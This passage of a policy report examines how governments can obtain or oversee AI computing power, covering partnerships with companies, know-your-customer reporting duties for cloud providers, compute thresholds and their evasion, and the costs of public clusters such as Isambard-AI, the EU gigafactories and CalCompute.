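| Reserving part of a cluster | Provider | Agency, within its part | As for cloud time | Yes, if the part is large enough |
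| Company-financed machine at a national laboratory | Company or both partners, depending on the contract | Each partner, for its share | Laboratory, as operator | Yes, on the largest planned machines |
| Federal land in return for capacity | Company | Company, except for the government's share | Agency; company's access depends on the lease | By the company; by the government only with a large share |
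| Company's model on a government machine | Government | Agency, within the model's licence | Agency | No, the model is already trained |
| Isolated facility for classified work | Government or an approved provider | Agency | Staff with security clearance | Possible, but expensive |

Renting cloud time is the simplest option, and money may not be the main obstacle. At 40% utilisation, a training run of GPT-4's estimated size would take about 14 million H100-hours, which would cost $28 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. Newer frontier models need more computing, and the agency would have to find thousands of chips on one network, all available at the same time. The Action Plan notes that customers for large-scale computing must often sign long contracts with hyperscalers, which most academics can't afford. It proposes a spot market, for immediate use, and a forward market, in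 which buyers fix a price now for computing they will use later.

Renting can also provide computing power while a new machine is being built. Argonne's deal with Nvidia and Oracle was to give researchers computing power immediately, while the companies built two supercomputers at the laboratory, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*.

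A compute credit is prepaid or donated time on a provider's machines. The Action Plan calls for more company computing in the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched in 2024. The pilot gives researchers and educators access to computing and data (House Science Committee, 2026). At $2 an hour, a $1 million credit buys 500,000 H100-hours, less than 4% of the estimate for GPT-4. If the provider prices the same hour at $4, the credit buys half as much, so the dollar value of a donation means little without the hourly price.

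An agency can reserve a fixed block of chips, paying for them whether or not it uses them. A cheaper option is a right to call on capacity in an emergency. The Action Plan recommends that the Defense Department negotiate agreements for priority access to commercial cloud computing in a crisis. Defense One (2025) incorrectly wrote that the plan itself grants this access.

An emergency access agreement has to specify whose work stops, and the provider would need contracts that let it interrupt other customers. A training run can restart from its last saved copy, but a bank or a hospital can't easily suspend a service. Emergency access is therefore better suited to urgent military use of finished models than to a training run that takes months.

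Under the Energy Department's new model, companies provide the capital and the computers, the department hosts the computers at national laboratories, and both sides share the computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026), Oak Ridge operates Lux, and about half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one server working for one hour) go to the Genesis Mission, with the rest available to AMD.

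The government gets half of Lux's hours, so it could use the whole machine for a large training run only if AMD gave up its half for that time. Lux has a peak of 20 exaFLOP/s (20×10¹⁸) in 8-bit arithmetic, and probably about half that in 16-bit, equal to roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a run the size of GPT-4's would take about 700,000 node-hours, or 40% of the government's yearly share. It would finish in two months on the whole machine, or almost four on the government's half.

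The two machines planned for Argonne are larger. Solstice will have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs and Equinox 10,000, and Verdict describes both as designed for training and running frontier models. If Solstice's chips match the GB200, it would have about a fifth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in the project, and Nvidia says it will include "industry investments and use cases". The government would therefore need its partners' consent to use the whole machine for one run.

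**Federal land.** The Action Plan directs agencies with large landholdings to find sites for data centres and their power plants. It doesn't require companies to provide computing in return, so each agency would have to negotiate for it in the lease. Even a small share could be useful. Five per cent of a one-gigawatt site would power about 24,000 GB200s, equivalent to 60,000 H100s, which could repeat GPT-4's estimated training run in ten days. As a landlord, the government would know the site's size and probably its power supply, but it would not see the company's data or training jobs unless the lease allowed it.

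**A company's model on a government machine.** In a reversal of the usual roles, the government owns the chips and the company supplies the model's weights (its parameters). Sensitive data can stay inside the agency, but the company has to trust the agency not to copy or leak its most valuable product. An agency could run a leading model on a machine far too small to train one. One Lux server has 2,304 gigabytes of GPU memory, and the largest Llama 3 model's parameters take up 810.

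**Isolated facilities.** Classified work often needs computers with no connection to the public internet. The Action Plan calls for security standards that would protect such data centres against the most capable foreign states, and for wider use of classified computing. An approved company can own and run the equipment if its staff have clearance. The drawback is cost, because neither partner can rent idle chips to ordinary customers. A cluster large enough for frontier training is therefore hard to justify unless the government has classified work to fill it between training runs.

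### Can a government depend on a voluntary partner?

The main objection to this policy is that a government can't depend on a partner who may refuse. A company can decline to renew a contract, give scarce chips to customers who pay more, or reject particular uses, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over Claude. An agency that has built its research or war plans around one supplier may have no replacement ready.

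Supporters can reply that voluntary cooperation becomes binding once the parties sign a contract. OpenAI became a leading developer on machines it rented under contract. An agency could likewise contract for a fixed number of chips, with agreed uses, a notice period and penalties for failure. The contract would also bind the government, an assurance companies need because the Genesis order depends on money from Congress and gives partners no rights they could enforce in court. Gil declined to give a figure when FedScoop asked about the programme's total cost (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*).

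The reply is convincing for ordinary research but less so for emergencies, because a company that breaks a contract may only have to pay compensation, and money can't replace chips the government needs that week. Physical control reduces this risk. AMD would find it difficult to withdraw the government's half of Lux overnight, since Oak Ridge runs the machine, whereas a cloud provider could close an account remotely.

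Contracts also bind only the companies that sign them. A contract could require a partner to report its own large training runs, but a developer that wants no government business has no reason to agree to that. The government could get all the computing power it contracted for and still not know what the largest private clusters were training.

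## The case for making cluster owners report and check their customers

A law could require every owner of a large cluster, including companies that want no government business, to report on it. Many supporters would also make compute providers check who is renting large numbers of chips and why, much as banks check who opens an account. The government would then learn about frontier training while it was under way, without having to buy or run any machines. The idea rests on the claim that chips are easier to regulate than anything else a developer needs.

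### Why chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to regulate AI through its hardware: large clusters are detectable, their owners can deny access to them, officials can count the chips, and few companies supply the chips. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four, and data, algorithms and talent high on none. The ratings are their own judgement, but the reasons are easy to follow.

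Large clusters are detectable because frontier training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 MW in 2023. Epoch AI's map of data centres partly supports the claim that large clusters are detectable, but in September 2026 the map was still missing more than half of the world's AI computing capacity. A reporting law would therefore add a good deal to what outsiders can find on their own.

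Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip that one customer is using is unavailable to others. Published algorithms are different because anyone can easily copy them. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips also have known speeds, so an official who knows how many a company has can calculate the largest training run it could complete in a given time, but there is no comparable measure of a research team's skill.

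The supply of chips is very concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Ownership is less concentrated, but seven companies (Amazon, CoreWeave, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI) still own most of the chips that the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. A regulator who got accurate answers from those seven would learn about most frontier training.

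Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate finished models too, but they think that would come too late for the worst risks. Training is the last stage at which a developer needs a cluster that is easy to notice. The trained model is a set of files that a thief or a foreign intelligence service can copy, and each copy can run on a few chips that regulators are unlikely to find.

### How a customer check would work

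US law makes banks identify their customers, find out who owns a client company, and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips. The scheme is meant to warn the government of sudden advances in AI and to close a gap in export controls. At the time, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could still rent one over the internet.

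A compute threshold would trigger the check. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate how many FLOP a customer has used from its bill, without looking at its code or data. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 and reviewing the level regularly. The provider would receive warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reached 100% before completing the check, the provider would cut off its access.

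Most checks would take place before training began. Orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and customers usually negotiate them with a sales team. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far less compute than a frontier developer.

The provider would ask the customer for proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. It would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25% of it. The customer would say what it wanted the chips for and name anyone it planned to sublet them to. The provider would check the answers against government registries, keep the records, and watch for later changes, such as signs that a customer that had ordered chips for inference was training a model.

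Cluster owners would report to a new unit in the US Department of Commerce, and only about customers that matched a high-risk profile. A customer would match it by, for example, appearing on a sanctions list, having strong links to a country of concern, failing to explain where its money came from, or requesting much more compute than current leading models needed.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expands the proposal by making the provider an intermediary between developers and the government. The provider would keep records of its customers and their use of chips, check those records against what customers have declared, and limit or end access for customers who break the rules. It would also protect customers' models against theft. Lennart Heim co-wrote this paper and the two earlier ones, so the three are better read as one argument developed over time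 than as independent endorsements.

### A customer with 50,000 chips

Suppose a developer rents 50,000 H100s on one network for 90 days. That is 108 million chip-hours, or $216 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP, nearly eight times the estimate for GPT-4. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have required the developer to report this training run, because it exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, but Trump has since revoked the order.

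The customer would reach Egan and Heim's original threshold on day 12. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the provider would get its first warning on day 30 and its second on day 47, and the customer would reach the threshold on day 59. An order this large would have prompted the check much earlier, when the two companies signed the contract.

The provider would have several kinds of information about the job. The table lists them, applying Heim and colleagues' survey of providers' data to this case.

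| Information | What it would show here | Do providers collect it? | Could the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment details, places of log-in | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | 50,000 H100s on one network for 90 days | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power and network data for the cluster | About 72 MW at full load, and the traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, at a cost in speed |
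| Activity of chips and memory in each server | Approximate utilisation | Some do | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | What the model is and what it learns from | No, by design | Not applicable |

The best evidence is therefore about quantity. Even that requires assumptions, because a bill shows how long a customer had the chips but not how well it used them. Below 26% utilisation, this customer would stay under 10²⁶ FLOP, and some real runs have been less efficient than that. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation, and by that estimate this customer would not reach the threshold. Using the H100's theoretical peak speed instead lowers the figure to about 38,000 chips. A law would have to specify the speed and utilisation that providers should assume, or two providers could reach opposite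 conclusions about the same order.

The total is also larger than any single run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because researchers also run experiments. This customer's largest run might use only 4×10²⁵ to 8×10²⁵ FLOP and fall below the reporting level. To check this, the provider would have to judge from power and network data whether the chips had trained one large model or several smaller ones, which is harder than adding up chip-hours.

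Under Egan and Heim's scheme, what a provider reports to the government would depend on the customer. If the customer were an American company with known owners and ordinary investors, the provider would complete the check, file the records and probably report nothing. In 2023 the size of the order might have counted as high-risk, but by 2026 several developers were using far more chips. The scheme is designed to find suspicious customers, so a respectable developer could train a very powerful model without appearing in any report.

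Heim and colleagues would close this gap by having the developer report its own training run to the Commerce Department and the provider compare that report with its records. The provider could also refuse to start the job until the developer proved that it had notified the government. If the figures didn't match, the provider would ask for an explanation and could refer the case to the regulator. The provider could then give the developer fewer chips or close the account, but it could not block one particular model without seeing the developer's code.

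A customer could also try to stay below the threshold by training for 45 days with one provider, saving a copy of the model and continuing with another. Each provider would count about 7.7×10²⁵ FLOP, enough to trigger the first warning but not the second. After the United States began requiring reports on bank transactions above $10,000, some customers split their transactions to avoid the reports, and Congress eventually made this a crime.

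Heim and colleagues suggest recording a customer's computing speed as well as its total, because a rate of 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s would reveal a frontier-sized job within days. Providers could also compare customer lists, although antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. They add that splitting a run across providers will become impractical as models grow, since a run of ten times the threshold would need more than ten providers. That is a good answer for very large runs, but a run only slightly over the threshold needs just two providers.

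### When the owner and the developer are the same company

When DeepMind trains a model on Google's own chips, there is no outside provider to check the customer, no invoice, and often no contract stating how many chips a project will use.

Companies that mainly use their own chips do a large share of frontier development. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had about 3.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, just over half of the capacity used by the five leading developers. A law that covered only rented chips would therefore miss about half of the activity it was meant to reveal.

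Both proposals would extend the duties to in-house use, so Google would have to treat DeepMind as a customer and keep the same records. This would close the legal loophole, but the report would still be prepared by employees of the company whose training run might face delay. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections by the regulator, protection for whistleblowers and operating licences that depend on honest reporting. They also mention a registry in which chip sellers record every sale and transfer. This would help with Meta and SpaceXAI, which buy most of their chips from Nvidia. Google designs its own, so the registry would have to cover the factories that make them.

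An outside provider isn't always independent of its customer either. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon has close financial ties to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit when the developer moves quickly. A provider that competes with its customer, as SpaceXAI does with Anthropic, has less reason to hide a violation but more reason to exploit what it learns about the customer's plans.

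### Proposals that ask for more than compute figures

Even an accurate report on chips leaves out much of what a government might want to know. By 2026, policy researchers were particularly interested in how far companies had automated their own AI research, because automation could speed up progress with little warning. A cluster that runs AI agents doing research may look much like one that serves customers.

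Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set out what the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would like companies to disclose. Tim Fist was also one of the main authors of *Governing Through the Cloud*. The new list covers five subjects:

- the science behind general AI progress
- how well AI systems perform specific research tasks
- how far each company has automated its research
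- how it manages the resulting risks, including any incidents
- the documents that describe the values and principles its models should follow

The group would make only part of this compulsory. It wants Congress to require disclosure about risk management, incidents and the documents on model behaviour, and to protect whistleblowers. Publishing the scientific information would stay voluntary, with encouragement from employees and industry bodies. The group cites OpenAI's detailed description of GPT-3 in 2020 as a precedent. But OpenAI did not publish even a compute figure for GPT-4, which shows the weakness of relying on voluntary publication.

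Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, released its own framework in October 2026. According to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This appears to go further than the Institute for Progress's proposal, which would require companies to explain how they manage the risks of automated research but not how much of it they do.

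Some members of Congress want broader disclosure. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes a House bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, write rules on disclosing training data and the computing power used in training. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that a Senate measure would also have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

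These proposals place the duty on the developer, so they apply to Google in the same way as to OpenAI. But the developer's answers are harder to check than compute figures, which a regulator can compare with a provider's bill, the number of chips or the site's electricity use. No similar outside record shows how much research a company has handed over to AI, so inspections and whistleblowers become more important.

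### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Reporting would expose information that developers value and competitors want. A bill for 50,000 chips, for example, reveals the rough size and timing of a company's next model. Egan and Heim predict a strong reaction from the industry if checks intrude on customers' privacy, and cite Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI.

The provider already has the billing data, however, so the added risk comes from passing it on. Heim and colleagues would have providers keep most records themselves and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They also hope customers will be able to use security features in newer chips to prove selected facts, such as whether they used a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully tested this method on commercial systems.

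Foreign customers have another reason for concern. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Promises that a provider will share little may not reassure a French or Indian developer. The provider could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based.

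On trade secrets, Fist and colleagues argue instead that the leading American and Chinese companies already understand most of the general technical facts, so publication would barely change their relative positions. They make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. The argument is plausible for general trends but weaker for an individual company's plans. For those plans, they argue that the public interest outweighs the commercial harm.

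A compute threshold would initially require checks on only a handful of customers, so the checks should cost far less in total than those in banking. Financial institutions in the United States, where banks have millions of customers, spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. If a compute check cost $1 million, it would add less than half a per cent to the price of the 50,000-chip order. A rule that covered every cloud customer would be much more expensive for the information it produced. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee made a similar criticism of a proposal to verify all foreign customers, saying that it would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and American competitiveness.

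Enforcement would cost money too. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. The agency that now polices these rules had a proposed budget of $229 million for 2024. An AI unit could be much smaller, but it would need staff who understood the technology well enough to challenge companies like Google.

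### Customers moving abroad

A developer that dislikes American rules could rent chips elsewhere. DayOne's site in Malaysia, for instance, has more than five times the capacity of the 50,000-chip order. Egan and Heim accept that if the United States acts alone, it could drive customers away from American providers and, over time, reduce what the US government can see.

The United States still has considerable influence because the five hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI computing capacity are American, and US law can bind them wherever their machines are. Heim and colleagues also discuss a "club" of countries that would have access to advanced chips only if they applied similar checks. They warn that this could hurt American chip companies and would work only while the United States and its allies kept their lead in hardware.

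If a foreign developer moves from an American cloud to a similar service in an allied country, that country's government can make the same check. The United States loses more control if the developer buys its own chips instead, because a provider can end a rental at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. This is why Egan and Heim oppose a complete ban on Chinese access to American clouds and prefer monitoring that access.

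### Compute as a measure of risk

The researcher Sara Hooker has raised a more basic objection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her 2024 argument that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". If she is right, regulators could have complete information about large clusters and still monitor the wrong developers.

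Developers can get a capable model with little training compute in several ways. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation), or continue training an existing model on a smaller dataset (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so the customer with 50,000 chips could fine-tune a model as large as its own in under a day. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised biology models also raise concerns about weapons, although they need little compute.

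Inference is another way around a threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model trained below the threshold may match one trained above it by using much more computation for each answer. This has limits, since a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times as much inference. But a threshold that counted inference would be difficult to write into law, because it would depend on how each customer used the model.

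Supporters reply that compute should only decide which developers deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler argue this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), calling compute thresholds "one tool among many" and treating tests of a model's capabilities as a supplement. Compute has the practical advantage that a provider can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

This argument answers Hooker better in the case of customer checks than in the case of laws that impose heavy duties at a fixed number of FLOP. Someone who rents 50,000 chips is worth identifying even if their model turns out to be harmless, and chip-hours add up the same way whether the customer is training a model or running one. The argument does not help with distillation, fine-tuning or small biological models, which need other safeguards.

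Any threshold will also need frequent changes, and there are reasons both to lower it and to raise it. As algorithms become more efficient, dangerous abilities may appear with less compute, which favors a lower threshold. But the number of large models is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10²⁵. A regulator that kept the threshold low would have many more developers to examine, most of them behind the frontier, but raising it would mean no longer checking developers whose models were as capable as those that had worried the regulator a few years earlier.

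## The case for publicly owned clusters

Reporting rules give a government information about company clusters, and partnerships give it some use of them, but companies still own most of the chips. Many university researchers and some public planners want governments and universities to own clusters. They argue mainly that outsiders can test AI models independently only if no company can withdraw their access to the machines. They also argue that a government whose staff never train large models will lose the skill to judge the companies that do. Ordinary science budgets can pay for clusters for academic research and for testing finished models, but not for one that matches the largest company cluster.

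### Independence, skill and control

Developers decide how much outsiders can learn about their models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) warn that academics will scrutinise influential models less without the computing power to work on them. They recommend nationally funded computing, with priority for work that companies are likely to neglect, such as safety research, interpretability (finding out how a model produces its answers) and models for neglected tropical diseases.

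A researcher who relies on a company's donated computing may also hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company. Public ownership removes that pressure, but it doesn't give researchers access to the company's models. A university can run Llama 3 on its own chips because Meta has published its weights. To test a model with unpublished weights, researchers usually send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can close their accounts however many chips the university owns. Full independence would require developers to share their weights too. Besiroglu and colleagues also suggest audits and "structured access", or controlled outside use of a company's model.

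Publishing a model's weights can greatly help researchers scrutinize it, even if they don't have large clusters. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers studying BERT-type models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled from 2019 to 2021.

One argument for publicly owned clusters is that people learn things from training models at scale that they don't learn from reading reports. Large clusters need dedicated engineers, whom universities often lack because individuals or small teams do most PhD research. The team that trained Apertus on the Swiss public supercomputer gained this kind of knowledge using 4,096 GPUs, about 2% of the number in Colossus. A government that mainly wants experienced staff therefore doesn't need one of the world's largest clusters.

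Advocates of "public AI" want public bodies to run AI services and give citizens a say in them. Daniel Romo directs a group planning CalCompute, a proposed public cluster in California. In StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026), he says "we need to reintroduce some democracy into this technology" and calls safety oversight a small part of that. His group also says on its Manifund fundraising page that small institutions handling medical or student records could work under publicly set terms instead of costly vendor contracts. These arguments support public control of a shared service, which could be quite small.

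### How far universities have fallen behind

Besiroglu and colleagues examined 650 notable machine-learning models and counted a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers produced about 81% in 2022. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, company laboratories built 16 on their own and academic institutions built one.

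In a more recent count cited by Allen and Taufer (2026) in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and universities produced none.

These figures overstate the universities' absence somewhat, because mixed teams of academics and company researchers have produced about a fifth of large-scale models since 2012. Academics also choose different questions, many of which need little computing. Besiroglu and colleagues found that when compute-related terms became 10% more common in a field's abstracts, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73%. Academics may have left those fields because they couldn't afford the chips, or because the remaining work had become more commercial than scientific.

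Surveys provide more direct evidence of a shortage. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four H100s at 40% utilisation would take more than six years to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. Australian university machines averaged 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

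The evidence is less clear on whether the shortage makes academic research less influential. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that institutions with more total computing speed tended to produce more-cited work, while the number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found almost the reverse in 13,921 papers from leading language-processing conferences. Total computing capability explained little of the difference in citations, and the number of GPUs had the more consistent link.

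Both studies rely on published papers, so they miss projects that researchers gave up for lack of chips. Citations measure influence among researchers, and a paper that carefully checks a company's safety claims may receive few citations. The results weaken the claim that academics need huge machines to do influential work, but they are poor evidence on whether academics can scrutinise frontier models.

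### What governments are building

**United States.** The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American plan for giving academics computing power. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years and combining machines from many providers instead of building one large cluster. The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million, just over 1% of the task force's proposed total, for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The operations centre is working out how a permanent resource will run.

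The Department of Energy owns much larger machines, but AI researchers can't count on using them. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons. The agency responsible for those weapons is also planning two supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, Mission for 2027 and Vision for 2028, according to ExecutiveGov's *LANL Transitions Most Production Computing to OpenCHAMI*. Both will combine traditional scientific computing with AI. Doudna, a machine planned for the department's computing centre in Berkeley, California, will also support AI training, but researchers in other fields, such as particle physics, will share it.

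Some universities have built their own clusters. The University of Utah's Redtail went online in summer 2026 at an estimated cost of $50 million, according to KPCW's *University of Utah’s ‘AI supercomputer’ debuts among fastest systems in the world* (2026). Philanthropists and public bodies paid for it, and the state legislature contributed $15 million. Utah's universities, state organisations and businesses can use it, and researchers whose projects are selected get six months of access and help from AI specialists.

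In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large computing sites that companies, universities and public authorities could use to train and run models. The EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion and expect at least €20 billion from private investors. Bidding closed on 12 November, and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027. The winners must open their sites within 18 months of signing contracts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

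The Commission sets the required size of a gigafactory relative to Europe's most powerful "AI factory", one of 19 existing centres that offer computing and support. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that up to four smaller gigafactories must start with at least as many advanced chips as that centre and later triple their capacity. Up to three larger ones must eventually have at least four times as many chips as the centre. That centre is probably the one built around JUPITER, a German public supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If so, a smaller gigafactory would eventually need about 72,000 chips and a larger one about 96,000. If each chip were as fast as a GB200, all seven sites together would equal about 1.4 million H100s, only slightly more than Colossus 2 had in November 2026.

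Much of the money is also uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, puts the amount committed at about €1 billion. That matches the EU's maximum contribution in the first phase, which is €100 million for each of four sites and €200 million for each of three.

Gigafactories would be only partly public. *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes the programme as industry-led, and the public side will buy computing time from the winning consortia. Contracts could protect that time, but company partners would have more influence over a gigafactory than they do over a university's own machine. The sites will also depend on foreign suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip companies, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that the US government could block chip sales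 to foreign projects that threatened American dominance.

**Britain.** The AI Research Resource gives British researchers access to several public machines. The largest is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and cost about £225 million. Each chip's GPU is similar to an H100, so the machine could complete a training run of GPT-4's estimated size in about 107 days at 40% utilisation. It is much smaller than the largest AI training clusters, but it gives academics thousands of chips on one network.

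California's 2025 law on frontier AI safety calls for a plan for CalCompute, a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably within the University of California. The platform has not been built. According to the legal text on CounselStack, state officials and legislative leaders would appoint a 14-member consortium to write the plan, but the provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

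The 2026 budget left CalCompute out. An independent group then formed its own consortium, with the approval of the state agency responsible, and expects to report by 1 January 2027. On 16 November that agency recommended building CalCompute as a publicly owned cluster where independent researchers could test advanced models. StateScoop reports that the agency would fund the cluster with a surcharge on the fees developers pay outside organisations to verify their safety work. This would give CalCompute income outside the state budget, but the amount would depend on how much verification developers buy.

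| Programme | Owner | Size | Cost | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | US government | about 44,000 H100-equivalents | $600 million | 2024 |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol | 5,448 GH200 chips | £225 million | 2025 |
| Redtail | University of Utah | 159th on the TOP500 | $50 million | 2026 |
| EU gigafactories | Industry-led consortia | perhaps 72,000–96,000 chips each | over €30 billion for seven | 2028–29 |
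| CalCompute | State of California | undecided | undecided | no date |

### What each goal would cost

El Capitan cost about $600 million and in March 2025 had 22% of the performance of Colossus. At that price per unit of performance, a machine equal to Colossus would have cost $2.7 billion, while Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. The national laboratories' discounts probably account for part of the difference. By November 2026 El Capitan had less than 4% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

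**Academic research.** A fully booked cluster of about 5,300 H100s could give 1,000 research teams a year the use of 64 chips for one month each. At Colossus's average price of $35,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the hardware would cost about $190 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the cost of a data centre at about $10 billion per gigawatt, so a building with enough power would add about $77 million. The total is close to what Britain paid for Isambard-AI.

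Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training it. For example, an evaluator might give Llama 3's largest version 10,000 tasks that require 100,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in total. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, sixteen H100s could finish in six days even at 10% utilisation. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost less than $5,000.

Some tests need more computing, such as fine-tuning a model to see whether an attacker could remove its safeguards. If fine-tuning took 1% of GPT-4's estimated training compute, 1,000 H100s could complete it in about six days. A cluster of that size would cost around $50 million to build. Getting the weights and hiring people who can design good tests is harder than building the cluster.

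If the trends from 2019 to 2025 continue, the leading AI training cluster in June 2030 will contain two million chips and need nine gigawatts of power. The hardware would cost about $200 billion and the buildings another $90 billion, together about 70% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on all capital projects in 2025. The forecast is uncertain, partly because no existing industrial facility uses nine gigawatts.

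However, a government wouldn't need the leading machine to train a frontier model. If the largest runs still need only about a tenth of the leading machine's performance, and costs fall in proportion to size, a machine for one frontier run in 2030 would cost about $29 billion. That is still around three times the National Science Foundation's annual budget, and it doesn't cover the computing needed for the experiments that precede the final run.

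| Goal | Illustrative machine | Power for chips and servers | Hardware and building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing finished models | 1,000 H100s | 1.5 MW | $50 million |
| Academic research | 5,300 H100s | 8 MW | $260 million |
| One frontier training run in 2030 | a tenth of the leading machine | 900 MW | $29 billion |
| Matching the leading machine in 2030 | two million chips | 9 GW | $290 billion |

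To stay at the frontier, a country would have to keep buying machines, as the companies do, so the price in the last two rows would also recur. If the trend continued, a government that matched the leader in 2030 would have only 40% of the leader's performance a year later. Some supporters would accept this recurring cost for a single national training project, but the arguments about academic research and independent testing don't require it.

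### Would public machines be outdated when they open?

The objection that slow purchasing makes public clusters obsolete on arrival is serious for frontier training. But a chip can remain useful for research long after companies stop using it for their largest models. Australian universities still found Nvidia's V100s valuable in 2024, seven years after their release.

Testing needs also grow more slowly than training needs. If a developer uses 100 times as much training compute and increases parameters and training tokens by the same factor, the new model has ten times as many parameters and needs ten times as much compute to produce each token. Evaluators would still have to upgrade their machines, especially if newer models also write much longer answers, but they wouldn't have to match the growth in training compute.

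The reply is weaker for research into training itself. Allen and Taufer report that the training compute of notable models doubles about every five months. At that rate, it would grow roughly 4,000-fold during a cluster's five-year life. A university could still study how abilities develop in small models, but the results might not apply to the largest ones. Developers could help by sharing copies of a model saved at different stages of training, although researchers would then depend on the companies again.

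A government could also avoid owning outdated chips by giving researchers money to rent new ones. The survey found that 85% of academic AI researchers had no cloud budget, which is evidence of a shortage of money that rental grants could also address. Renting an H100 for five years at $2 an hour would cost about $88,000. Buying one, with its share of the building and five years of electricity at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost about $55,000. Before counting staff, owning is therefore cheaper if researchers use the chips more than about 60% of the time. Falling rental prices would raise that figure, while purchase discounts like those the national laboratories receive would lower it.

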